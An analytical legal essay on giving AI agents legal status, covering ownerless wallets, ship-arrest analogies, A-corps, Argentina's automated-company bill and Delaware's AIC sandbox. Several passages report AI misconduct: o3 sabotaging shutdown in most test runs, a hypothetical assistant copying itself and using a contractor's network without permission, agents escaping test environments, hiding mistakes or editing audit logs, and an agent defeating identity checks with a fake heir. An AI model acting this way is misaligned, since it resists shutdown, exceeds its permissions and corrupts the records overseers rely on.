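The sanctions could deter law-abiding Americans, but the pools kept running. The Fifth Circuit noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force. Congress could broaden the statute, as the court suggested, but that would only make using the contracts a crime again. The irreversible step was the 2020 ceremony, two years before the government acted. Shutting down such a contract is not quite impossible, since Ethereum's participants halted a rogue contract called The DAO in 2016,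 though they had to split the network to do it.

Software that nobody controls can still make money for people. Most Tornado Cash users who wanted to avoid being traced paid a middleman, called a relayer, to cover the network fee for a withdrawal. For most of these transactions, the relayer also paid a charge, which another contract passed on to holders who had locked up TORN, a Tornado Cash token. The trial court had treated this revenue as an interest in the pools, but the Fifth Circuit said that Tornado Cash did not profit from the unchangeable contracts themselves.

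An AI agent would probably get less protection from this ruling than the pools did. People can own the coins in its wallet, and whoever has the key can exclude everyone else, so the coins pass both tests that the pool contracts failed. But the statute also requires a foreign interest in the property. If no person has any interest in the wallet, the sanctions might not apply, and the Fifth Circuit did not have to consider such a case.

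### The arrested ship

Joel Leibo and three colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that courts should be able to hold an AI itself accountable when nobody can find its owner. Argentina's government uses a version of this argument to support its bill.

Their model comes from maritime law. If a ship damages a pier and the shipowner is hiding behind shell companies in a country that won't cooperate, the pier's owner can sue the ship itself. Officers arrest the ship in port, and if nobody comes to defend it, the court sells it and pays the claim from the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

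They consider and reject a simpler rule that every agent must have a human or corporate sponsor. Owners die or hide behind anonymous companies, and an owner who can be found may argue that the agent's decision was unforeseeable. They also worry about ownerless agents that people have come to rely on. An agent that settles commercial disputes might keep running for years after its owner is gone and become as hard to shut down as a bank that is too big to fail.

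The proposal would require agents to register so that a court could arrest software that has no fixed location. A registrar would check each agent, perhaps take a deposit, and issue a title that gives it the right to trade. The companies that run large AI models would refuse to serve agents without a valid title, so a court could punish an agent by taking its title away. An agent that lost its title would be treated like a medieval outlaw. Other agents could be penalized for dealing with it, and the rules might even let them take its assets.

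A sanctioned agent could evade the sanction by copying itself and registering the copy under a new name, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start a "phoenix" company to escape its debts. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes several remedies, including a permanent record of which agent created which, probation for new agents, and rules that pass an agent's bad reputation on to its descendants.

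The comparison with ships has a legal weakness because, as Alexander and colleagues point out, a lawsuit against an object gives the object no legal standing. They cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, an 1828 Supreme Court case. Such a suit lets a court decide who gets the goods when the owner is unknown or absent, and the decision binds everyone with an interest in them. If this is right, a court could hear a claim against a wallet without treating the agent as a person in any sense, and the maritime precedent supports allowing such claims but not giving the agent legal status.

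A ship has to come into port, where officers can board it. The registration scheme relies on a similar constraint, because an agent needs a model to run on. That gives courts a good deal of leverage over agents that use the big companies' models, but much less over agents that use open models, which anyone can download.

If the model companies can refuse to serve unregistered agents, they can also refuse ownerless ones, so enforcement does not require a new legal status. The status would mainly be useful for ownerless agents that a government wants to keep running, because it would let them continue and pay claims from their own funds.

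### A fund like a Roman slave's

Other scholars would give AI systems a few powers at a time. They often start from the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master could set aside for a slave to trade with. The slave made the deals himself, although he was not a legal person. The fund still belonged to the master, whose liability for the slave's business debts was limited to its value.

*A Conceptual Framework for Legal Personality and Its Application to AI*, by Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor, describes how AI systems could gain legal status gradually. At first, systems that meet technical standards could make contracts, but the rights and duties would belong to their owners or users. The law would then cap the owners' liability at what they had committed to the system. The system would by then look much like a party to its own contracts, and a legislature could decide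 whether to make it a legal person.

Diana Mocanu, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, supports a limited legal status for AI systems in *Degrees of AI Personhood*. Under her proposal, a certified system could make binding deals with the assets assigned to it, and any damages would come out of those assets. She says compulsory insurance may also be necessary. The duty of care would depend on the system's certification, which a distributed ledger would record.

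These powers would be easy to take back, at least in the early stages. The owner would be entitled to any surplus left after paying claims and could withdraw it, the certifier could cancel the certificate, and the legislature could repeal the liability cap. This would change if the system became a full legal person that owned its fund, because there might then be no one entitled to the surplus.

Unlike a Roman slave, who could make only one deal at a time, an AI agent could copy itself and make several at once. Suppose Ines's company assigns $10,000 to an agent, and the agent starts ten copies of itself, each of which orders $5,000 worth of kettles on credit. The suppliers are owed $50,000 but can claim only against the $10,000 fund, so they get 20 cents on the dollar. To prevent this, the copies would have to share a record of what they had already promised, and suppliers would have to be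 able to see it.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) criticises the whole analogy, arguing that slave law is a poor foundation for a modern statute and that legislatures can already create corporate structures for AI. It also argues that any limit on liability should be transparent and follow the rules that bind other companies. That last point is hard to answer, because Ines can already cap her losses by putting the agent in an LLC. A separate cap for AI funds would give her the same protection, but her suppliers would be worse off unless it came with public records as good as those for LLCs.

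### Company or individual

The gradual approach leaves open whether an AI would become a person the law creates, like a company, or one the law only recognises, like a human being. Alexander and colleagues call the second status "legal identity" and regard the two as mutually exclusive.

Legal identity brings much more than the powers a statute lists for a company. The United Nations defines it as a person's basic characteristics, such as name, sex, and date and place of birth, registered by an authority. Besides due process and the right to life, it usually brings freedom from slavery and freedom of conscience and speech. It ends with a death certificate and has no equivalent to dissolving a company.

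Alexander and colleagues expect the law to become incoherent if it treats every future AI as an object. People may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, but an object can't marry or inherit. Alexander and colleagues would still legally recognise only systems that are "suitably advanced" and "suitably individuated".

The second condition is the difficult one. If somebody copies the software that runs a company, there is still only one company, with one bank account and one set of debts, but if the copied system has its own legal identity, the state has to decide whether there are now two individuals. If it counts each copy as an individual, anyone with enough computers could create a thousand holders of the right to life in an afternoon. Otherwise, it has to explain which copy owns the property and whether deleting the other is a killing. A government that thought it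 might need to reverse its decision would do better to choose the company form.

### Which copies count as one party

When AIs can copy themselves, it can be hard to tell which one did what, and this is a problem even if nobody proposes giving them rights. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult AIs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and no one can say which of the others approved the connection or how many agents there were.

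Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems in identifying AIs. "Thin" identity ties each act to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the system that misbehaved. They think the law will need both because agents will increasingly make decisions their owners never see.

One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, so an order placed without the certificate would not count as the A-corp's. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on narrower permissions to other AIs.

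Identifying the party by its certificate avoids the question of what an AI really is. Seventeen copies that act under one certificate are one party, and a copy without access to the certificate is not part of that party. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs themselves to control who can act for an A-corp, because it would hold the money and computing power they need for their goals. A manager that gave broad permissions to an AI with different goals could lose everything. Arbel and colleagues predict that badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt, and that the survivors would respond to fines and damages much as a single rational agent would.

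The prediction rests on economic reasoning, with little experimental evidence so far. The most relevant experiment that Arbel and colleagues cite is by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models care what happens to their copies. They argue that the A-corp works whether or not a model cares about its copies, provided the copies are in the same A-corp.

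The theory is weaker for an A-corp that is nearly bankrupt, because it has little to lose from a fine, and for short-lived schemes that end before competition can eliminate them. It also doesn't cover an AI that leaves the A-corp and has its own wallet. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

Withdrawing this status would be simpler than withdrawing a memberless LLC's. A legislature could abolish the legal form or allow individual certificates to be cancelled, and in either case a human owner would receive the surplus.

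*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which AI has no legal status. Every agent would carry a credential showing that it is anchored to an identified legal person, without revealing who that is, and whether that person acts as, for example, a trustee. A copy of the agent would presumably need its own credential before anyone dealt with it, and the income would belong to the legal person behind the agent. But a legal person can be a company. If the rules accepted Ines's memberless LLC as the anchor, the agent would pass every check with no human behind it.

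### Whether status rewards owners for disappearing

The main objection to giving ownerless agents a legal status is that it gives owners a reason to abandon them. Suppose Ines has an agent with $10,000 in its wallet that might cause $1 million of damage. As its known owner, she could face a claim for the full amount. If the law treats an ownerless agent as responsible for itself and nobody can trace the agent to her, its victims can collect only the $10,000. If she has kept a secret copy of the key, she can continue taking the profits. Hu and Fangting argue that legal personhood "would ratify this transition rather than prevent it".

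Leibo and colleagues would reply that some agents will lose their owners whatever the law does, because people die or lose their keys. That is true, but a court would struggle to tell those agents from ones whose owners went into hiding. A better reply is to require money for compensation to be set aside in advance. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests doing this through a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance. If the required cover were $1 million instead of $10,000, Ines's disappearance would cost the victims nothing, and she would have to fund the cover or pay the premiums before she left. This works only to the extent that somebody can estimate the harm beforehand.

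A legislature could also punish abandonment, as many do for animals, although the punishment would deter only owners who expected to be found. Or it could reserve the status for agents with a known human owner, as the A-corp does. An owner who vanished would then put the agent's legal capacity at risk, so the incentive would run the other way. (Goldstein and Salib have separately argued for giving AIs economic rights as a way to keep the peace with humans.)

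Hu and Fangting tested a strict ownership rule in a work of design fiction. They wrote an imaginary Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir does, registered humans vote on a new steward, and if the vote fails, the agent passes to a common pool. They then used language models to help look for ways to defeat the standard. Thieves could forge a death certificate to take over a living person's agents. An automatic transfer at death could give someone a motive for murder. In the last attack, the agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names a fake human as its own heir.

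Each fix called for stricter identity checks, which made a fake identity more valuable. An exercise like this can show only that an attack is conceivable. But human criminals already use front men and anonymous companies, so the last attack would need little more than an agent that can hire people.

A single check at registration would therefore do little, because the owner could leave afterward, as an LLC's only member can after the filing. A registrar could require the owner to renew in person every year, which would reveal owners who had died and many who had never existed. An agent without a renewal would lose its title, and the registrar could pay claims from the agent's deposit and give the rest to the heirs or the state. The $30,000 of ether in a sealed wallet would still be out of reach, so the deposit would have to be large enough to cover claims without it.

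## Argentina's proposal for non-human corporations

Argentina's proposal came from its government, unlike most proposals for a legal form that suits AI, which have come from scholars. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 company law. A few of the bill's 277 articles deal with companies that AI would run. Days later, Milei described the plan in the *Financial Times* in terms that go well beyond the bill's text.

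### What Milei announced

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, explained the economic aim in a speech while his ministry was still drafting the proposal. He predicted that AI agents would account for 90% of GDP within ten years, according to the business newspaper El Cronista. If Argentina gave them a legal form, he said, the country would have 50 million people and 500 million AI agents, and the agents would produce for the whole world but pay taxes in Argentina.

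Milei and Sturzenegger published their newspaper article, "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself", in early June. They promised to leave AI unregulated, keep corporate tax low, and create the "non-human corporation", a company run by AI agents or robots in which "human shareholders may participate, but are not required" (quoted in The Nerve, 2026). They also called limited liability "not a luxury for such entities" but "a precondition for their existence", according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams*.

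Like a memberless LLC, a company without human shareholders could keep its profits indefinitely, and Argentina would receive only the tax.

### Who could own an automated company

Article 14 of the government's May draft of the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional) defines an "automated company" as a company of any ordinary type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other people for its normal operation. Such a company must declare in its bylaws that it is automated and put the word *Automatizada* in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm that its systems cause. The article contains no other rules. The bill as sent has the same definition, labelling rule and liability rule, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*.

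None of this lets an AI own anything. Under article 1, a company needs one or more persons who contribute to it, share its profits and bear its losses. Article 10 requires the bylaws to identify each partner, who may be a human or a legal person, and an AI agent is neither. Infobae's commentary on the bill, *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026), also concludes that the partners will still be humans or legal persons. All the shareholders could be companies, so in a narrow sense the bill doesn't require human shareholders, but current law already accepts companies as partners.

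Someone might try to get round this with a shareholder that has no people behind it. Suppose Ines's memberless LLC in Virginia buys every share of an Argentine automated company. Article 24 allows one company to own another, and article 10 requires a corporate partner to give its address, registration details and tax number, but not to name a human. But according to El Cronista's *Sociedades con IA*, Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the government's company inspectorate, told Congress that the text covers only companies that identify their partners or ultimate beneficiaries, in line with international standards against money laundering. Ines's LLC has no beneficiary to name, so it should fail that test, and Milei's ownerless corporation would be possible only if officials didn't ask for one.

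The draft is more permissive about management. Article 14 doesn't mention directors. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the bill as sent would let AI agents replace humans on the board, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*. If they are right, Ines could own an automated company in which no human holds any office. She would still be its shareholder, so she could presumably replace the board and collect the profits. Article 1 also lets the bylaws send profits anywhere, so she could commit them all to buying the agent more computing power.

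### Who pays for the damage

Say Ines puts $10,000 into her Argentine company, and its agent buys a batch of badly wired kettles that cause $60,000 of fire damage. The victims can claim the company's $10,000. Under article 18, Ines loses only what she agreed to contribute, even if the company also owes wages and taxes.

Article 3 allows a court to hold the company's owners liable if somebody used it to break the law or to frustrate other people's rights. The claimant doesn't have to prove an intention to defraud. That partly answers Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI, who doubts that anyone could prove malice or negligence when algorithms with no will made the decisions. But an agent's careless purchase is probably not the kind of abuse that article 3 covers, so the victims would most likely bear the other $50,000. Infobae's commentator worries that many automated companies would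 own little besides their computers.

Some supporters are attracted by the limit on liability. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, reports an example from the technology investor Dave Blundin, who says the world's largest asset manager has an AI adviser that is 99.9% accurate but can't use it in the United States for fear of lawsuits over the other 0.1%. If that adviser answered a million questions, it would get about a thousand wrong. Putting it in a company with few assets would shift the cost of those errors to customers without reducing it.

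The bill draws on a paper by Emiliano Kargieman, chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic. His proposal included insurance, supervisory bodies, a committee of humans with joint liability, and a switch to turn the system off. According to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, the bill does not specify any of these.

### Decentralised organisations under articles 258 to 265

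The bill also creates a new type of company for DAOs, the blockchain organisations that several US states already recognise. Software could run some or all of a DAO's governance, including making decisions and distributing profits. Under article 259, participants would hold tokens or similar digital certificates.

Article 260 requires a DAO to have human administrators and to register each one's appointment and departure, even though a DAO sounds further from human control than an automated company. Sturzenegger gave Congress a looser description, in which AI administers the DAO and humans may take part. The human administrators required by the text may still have little power, because a person can hold the office without being able to change what the software does.

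Article 261 requires the founding document to name the promoter who signs it. The document must also explain how the software will stop anyone from acquiring or transferring tokens without first being identified. An AI agent with an anonymous wallet would fail this identity check.

The DAO's assets cover its debts and any harm its software causes. An administrator is personally liable for deliberate wrongdoing, for abusing the office, and for breaking the law, the bylaws or instructions, but not merely because the software did damage. The promoter shares liability for what the DAO does before it is registered, and is released from that liability once it is. Officials can ask how the technology works, but need a court order to see trade secrets.

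Article 265 adds special grounds for dissolution:

- it becomes permanently impossible to run the main software;
- the DAO loses access to the software for good, through no fault of the token holders;
- a change to the software removes or undermines the checks on who holds tokens.

The third ground is a useful safeguard, because the company would lose its legal basis if an AI rewrote the code to let anonymous wallets in. The first two have a practical problem. A liquidator has to collect the company's assets before paying anyone, so if the assets are locked in a smart contract that nobody can operate, creditors will remain unpaid after the company is dissolved.

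### The rival bill and the August retreat

A competing bill would amend the 1972 law and keep most of it. The Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* also recognises automated companies and DAOs, and gives both limited liability. But article 21 requires every automated company to appoint a human who lives in Argentina and is responsible for the system's lawful operation and for the company's tax, labour and consumer protection duties.

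If the post stays empty for 30 days, the administrators, and any partners who tolerated the vacancy, become personally liable for debts that arose during it. The penalty falls on the people most likely to fill the post. The company survives, whereas under the US uniform act an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member.

All automated companies would have to keep records from which a court could reconstruct important decisions, and larger or riskier ones would also need insurance. A DAO that hid its owners would lose limited liability, and whoever governed it in practice or profited from it would have unlimited liability for its debts. These rules address Infobae's worry about empty companies better than article 14 does. Article 21 makes a human responsible but doesn't expressly let that person overrule or stop the software, so it doesn't secure meaningful human control.

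The government has since moved in the same direction. Senators whose votes it needed objected that AI could weaken accountability by letting people hide behind a computer program or the company's own assets. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced a change that would require every automated company to name a responsible person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called it a retreat. Sturzenegger reportedly agreed to the change and helped write it.

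At a Senate hearing in August, registry officials from La Pampa and La Rioja raised an objection unrelated to AI, arguing that the bill intrudes on provincial powers, according to El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. The bill was still in committee in late September. The government then left it off the eleven-item agenda it set for Congress's extraordinary sessions in December, according to Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026). On 3 December it added two other bills, which would otherwise have had to wait until March, according to Perfil's *Milei sumó a extraordinarias dos proyectos de aliados clave* (2026). The companies bill will presumably have to wait until then.

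### Harari's reply and Milei's rebuttal

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the *Financial Times* under the headline "We must not grant AI agents legal personhood". His first objection was that the threat of prison would not restrain a machine as it does a human executive, so nobody would be left to hold accountable when things went wrong.

Harari also compared legal personhood to a master key that opens the financial, economic and political systems. An AI that can act as a company can buy, hire, invest, sue people and donate money. He warned that a country that allowed this might become an "AI-state", where non-human corporations would govern the inhabitants. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him and argued that agents should have "no more rights or freedoms than a laptop computer".

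Later in June, Milei replied that legal personhood would make AI agents easier to govern. Once they were inside the legal system, he wrote, the authorities could monitor, fine, disable or dissolve them, cancel their certification, or seize their assets. He added that Harari himself had praised limited liability in his book *Sapiens*. Sidley dislikes Milei's plans for deregulation but agrees that personhood would make AI agents easier to control.

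The rebuttal is fairly strong on dissolving individual companies. Under article 12 of the May draft, a company can be validly served with court papers at an electronic address. Under article 17, a court can dissolve a company whose main activity is continuously committing crimes. The liquidator pays the creditors, and the rest goes to the state for public education. Partners who prove their good faith keep their share. A criminal automated company would therefore have a recipient for its surplus, which a memberless LLC lacks.

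Milei's bill contains fewer powers than he listed. Article 14 doesn't create a certificate that could be cancelled or a way to disable an agent, and article 2 would stop company registries from adding their own conditions. A fine can't collect more than the company owns, and a company whose agent was merely careless wouldn't meet article 17's test. Dissolving a company doesn't necessarily stop its software.

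### Could Argentina repeal it?

All of Milei's measures apply to one company at a time, so they don't answer the question of general withdrawal.

Repeal looks legally manageable. An automated company is an ordinary company with a label, so it would keep its property and contracts if Congress repealed article 14. It would probably keep its AI too, since the repeal would remove only the label and the sentence on liability. To end AI control of companies, Congress would have to require every company to have a human director with the power to overrule the software.

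The bill would abolish several older types of company, including general and limited partnerships, and give existing ones a year to convert into another type. A law repealing the chapter on DAOs could treat them the same way. Human partners can vote to convert, but a DAO whose software allows no such vote might have to wind up instead.

The economic cost of repeal depends on whether the policy succeeds. If there were a few hundred automated companies, Argentina could give them a year to appoint human directors and would lose little tax revenue. But if Sturzenegger's forecast came true and tax receipts were proportional to output, about nine-tenths of the revenue would come from AI agents. They would sell mostly to customers abroad and could move to another country that offered the same terms, so a government that depended on their taxes would find it hard to threaten them with repeal. Harari's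 master key matters most in this case, because the agents could spend their money on lawsuits and political donations to oppose repeal.

Alejandro Rodríguez, a former deputy, doubted that Argentina would be the only country with such companies and said they could multiply its GDP sixfold without creating any jobs. Most Argentines would then benefit mainly through public spending, so a repeal would affect them through budget cuts.

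### Amsterdam and Batavia

Milei and Harari both referred to the Dutch East India Company. Milei credits its founding in 1602 with giving the world limited liability and releasing the full potential of capitalism. He wrote, "Let Buenos Aires be for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail," as quoted in RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026).

Limited liability encourages people to invest, which is a good reason to give it to human shareholders, but Argentine law already does that. A company that no human owns has no human shareholders to encourage. The comparison is therefore weakest for the kind of company Milei announced, unless he means that lenders and suppliers should bear the risk instead.

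Harari chose the example of Batavia, now Jakarta, the port on Java from which the Dutch East India Company ruled people to enrich itself. Futurism also mentions the company's massacres and slave trade. But the company could rule because the Dutch state had granted it a monopoly and the right to wage war. The Argentine bill gives automated companies no public powers. An AI-state would have to arise through dependence on these companies' money, which is possible but would be much slower than conquest.

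Batavia also undermines Harari's argument about prison. Humans directed the Dutch company throughout, and a court could have jailed any of them, yet the abuses went on for generations. Being able to jail a company's directors does little to prevent abuse if the state profits from the company and prefers not to punish anyone.

Neither man mentioned that the 1602 charter ran for only 21 years, after which the Dutch state had to decide whether to renew it. Article 14 has no expiry date, so automated companies would keep their status until a later Congress voted to end it.

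## Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company and its expiry date

Delaware is considering a law on AI-run companies that would expire after three years unless legislators voted to extend it. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a company managed by an AI agent, and allow AICs only inside a supervised trial that officials call a regulatory sandbox. Governor Matt Meyer announced the sandbox in July 2025, according to the state's Delaware News (2025). John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the main drafter of the text, dated 2 June 2026. Quinn (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature, which returns in January.

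The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) has two main chapters. Chapter 80 sets up the trial and its time limits. Chapter 81 describes the company and is written like a permanent statute. Several of the draft's problems come from how the two chapters fit together.

### One owner and an AI manager

An AIC has exactly one member, which provides the capital and is entitled to the profits. The member designates an AI agent as manager to run the business. The company can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, as long as it keeps to the statement of purpose in its public filing. It can do any lawful business except banking.

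The member can read all the company's records, change how the agent works, or close the company at any time. It can also pay itself the profits without the agent's consent, provided that enough capital stays in the company. Membership alone doesn't authorize it to sign or cancel the company's contracts, so it would overrule the agent mainly by modifying or replacing it. If the member were a human who understood the agent, these powers would come fairly close to meaningful human control.

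Under Chapter 81, the member can be either a human or a Delaware company. The trial is narrower, because only an "entity" can apply and the definition excludes individuals. Ines couldn't take part as an individual, but her shop's LLC could apply and become the member if she had formed it in Delaware.

In the trial, an AIC can test its business only on other organisations, so it could sell kettles to a hotel but not to a hotel guest. Before any deal, it must tell the other side who its member is, when the test will end, and that the state doesn't endorse it.

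### Capital and the member's shield

The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The AIC must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets. It must also hold at least that amount in cash or short-term securities. The draft doesn't give a figure for the minimum.

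In return, the member gets limited liability. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that this works as it does in any LLC. Section 81-303(c) adds a protection that matters more for software. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted, the member is not liable just because the AIC was its tool or agent.

The shield has two exceptions. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include conduct the member should have known was illegal. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. As in an ordinary LLC, the member stays liable for its own wrongs, such as choosing the agent carelessly.

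*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a failure to capitalise the company as a further exception. (John Nay co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article on AI-run companies, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.) But if the AIC has too little capital, the draft itself only lets a claimant argue that it was the member's tool or agent, and the claimant still has to win that argument.

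### Who pays for a $500,000 fire

Suppose Ines's LLC forms an AIC to supply hotels. The AIC has $150,000 in cash and no debts, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum at $50,000, so it is adequately capitalised. Its agent buys a batch of faulty heaters, one of them sets fire to a hotel kitchen, and the AIC owes the hotel $500,000.

The AIC would pay the first $150,000, minus any annual tax it owes the state. That tax is $1,000, and Delaware would collect it before the hotel is paid. The draft can be read two ways on who bears the other $350,000.

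Under section 81-303(a), the hotel would probably bear the loss, because the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise".

Section 81-402(b) obliges the member, Ines's LLC, to put in more money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised. With a debt of $500,000 and a minimum of $50,000, the AIC needs assets of just over $550,000. It has $150,000, so Ines's LLC would owe it a little over $400,000. Section 81-403(c) lets the AIC's creditors enforce that obligation. The hotel would receive its full $500,000, and the AIC would keep about $50,000.

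On the second reading the member has almost no limited liability, which can't be what Zeberkiewicz had in mind when he compared the AIC to an ordinary LLC. A judge who preferred the first reading could still give the creditors' right some purpose by letting them collect capital that the member should have put in before the fire, but the wording of section 81-402(b) isn't limited to that. Ines's LLC might also dissolve the AIC the morning after the fire and argue that a company in liquidation no longer needs its capital topped up. The draft doesn't address this either.

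Even on the second reading, the hotel can collect only what the member has. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised themselves, but the draft requires no later check, and Ines's LLC might have only $20,000 left by the time of the fire. The LLC's own limited liability would protect Ines herself. Critics have asked whether the state should require insurance or a guarantee from a parent company, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Insurance seems better, because it would pay the hotel whichever reading a court chose.

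### What the agent knew, and the log

Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what somebody knew and intended, which is hard to establish for software. Under Section 81-103, the law would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

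If the manufacturer's recall notice for the heaters was in the agent's training data, the AIC would be presumed to have known they were dangerous, even if the agent never used the notice when it placed the order. Because "can derive" covers anything the agent could have worked out, a more capable agent would give its company more presumed knowledge. The AIC could presumably rebut this, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, and Fasken considers it uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

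They also don't extend to the member. They would help the hotel win its case against the AIC, but the AIC has only $150,000. To hold Ines's LLC liable under one of the exceptions to the shield, the hotel would have to show what the LLC itself knew or should have known.

The evidence would come largely from a log. The agent must document every action in a signed record, and an electronic symbol can count as a signature. The member must keep these records for at least two years after the trial. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee behind the draft, said an attorney would review the logs. The June text gives the Secretary of State a right to inspect them but doesn't require an attorney's review. Fasken describes another safeguard,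 that the agent must check limits encoded in it before each action, but the June text doesn't include this either. The sandbox committee could add both by rule.

WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that AI companies disclosed dozens of incidents in 2026 in which their models escaped test environments or hid mistakes. Fasken mentions reports of agents manipulating audit logs. An investigator can't rely on a log that the agent under investigation could have edited. Bank statements and customers' copies of orders would expose some false entries, but they wouldn't show why the agent chose those heaters.

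### When the trial ends

Three time limits apply. The sandbox lasts 30 months from its start, each company's test can last up to 24 months, and the whole act expires 36 months after enactment. The trial starts six months after enactment unless the Secretary of State starts it sooner. If the draft became law on 1 July 2027 and she didn't, the dates would be:

- 1 January 2028: the trial opens.
- Early May 2028: the last chance for an AIC to register and still fit in a 24-month test and 60 days of winding down.
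- 1 July 2030: the trial ends and the act expires.
- About the end of 2030: the sandbox committee's final report is due, six months after the last test.

The report on how the act had worked would therefore be due about six months after legislators had to decide whether to extend the act. By then, the committee responsible for writing the report would also have lost its legal basis. The committee may publish interim reports but doesn't have to. Even if the trial opened on the day of enactment, the final report might not arrive until the act was about to expire. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise the legislature "a full record" for its decision, but the draft doesn't guarantee one.

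Section 81-203(c) gives every AIC "perpetual duration", subject to limits in other state law, which presumably include the act's expiry clause. A more serious problem is that AICs could still exist when the act expires, because the draft requires a member to stop the business it was testing but not to dissolve the company. Suppose Ines's LLC has ended the sales to hotels, but its AIC still has $150,000 and a warehouse lease. On 1 July 2030 the statute that made the AIC a legal person would lapse, and neither the bank nor the landlord could be sure that the AIC still existed. One more clause could solve this, either by turning each remaining AIC into an ordinary LLC with the same member or by keeping the old rules in force until it had wound up.

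Some rules in chapter 81 would barely have time to operate before it expires. For instance, the state would have to cancel an AIC that hasn't paid its tax for three years, and some creditors would have three years to sue after a company announces its dissolution. Such rules make more sense in a permanent statute. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move chapter 81 into the state's ordinary law if AI agents prove beneficial and responsible. Section 81-901 would still let the legislature amend or repeal the chapter at any time, including for existing AICs, a power that US legislatures have long reserved over company charters.

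### Closing one company

Each applicant must submit plans for winding down its test on schedule, early by choice, or suddenly if the state orders it to stop. If the business involves continuing duties, section 8009(c) requires the member to keep performing them after the test ends or find someone else who will. Suppose the AIC sells a year of heater maintenance to a hotel in the 23rd month of its test. When the test ends a month later, Ines's LLC has to service the heaters for the remaining eleven months or pay another firm to do it.

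This is a sensible way to reduce the cost of reversal. Much of the loss that customers would otherwise suffer would fall on the owner, who knew the end date from the start. Again, customers are protected only to the extent that the owner can pay.

Applicants must also swear that they have the "technical and operational ability to terminate" their agent when the test ends or the state revokes permission, but the draft doesn't require them to demonstrate it. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told WHYY that Delaware's sandbox is a legal framework and shouldn't be confused with the sealed computing environments that contain software. He compared the two to a fire code and a firewall. The distinction is fair, but the oath concerns technical containment. If the agent had copies on other people's servers, or a wallet whose keys nobody could extract, the state could dissolve the AIC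 and the agent would keep operating. Officials would learn more by watching applicants shut down their agents before admitting them to the sandbox.

The Secretary of State can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the member is breaking the law, going beyond its approved plan, or acting against public policy. The member can appeal to the sandbox committee, which she chairs. Seven of the committee's ten voting members are the Secretary, her two appointees and the governor's four appointees, and a decision takes six votes. The draft rules out any further appeal, including judicial review under the state's administrative procedures law, though a court might still hear a constitutional claim.

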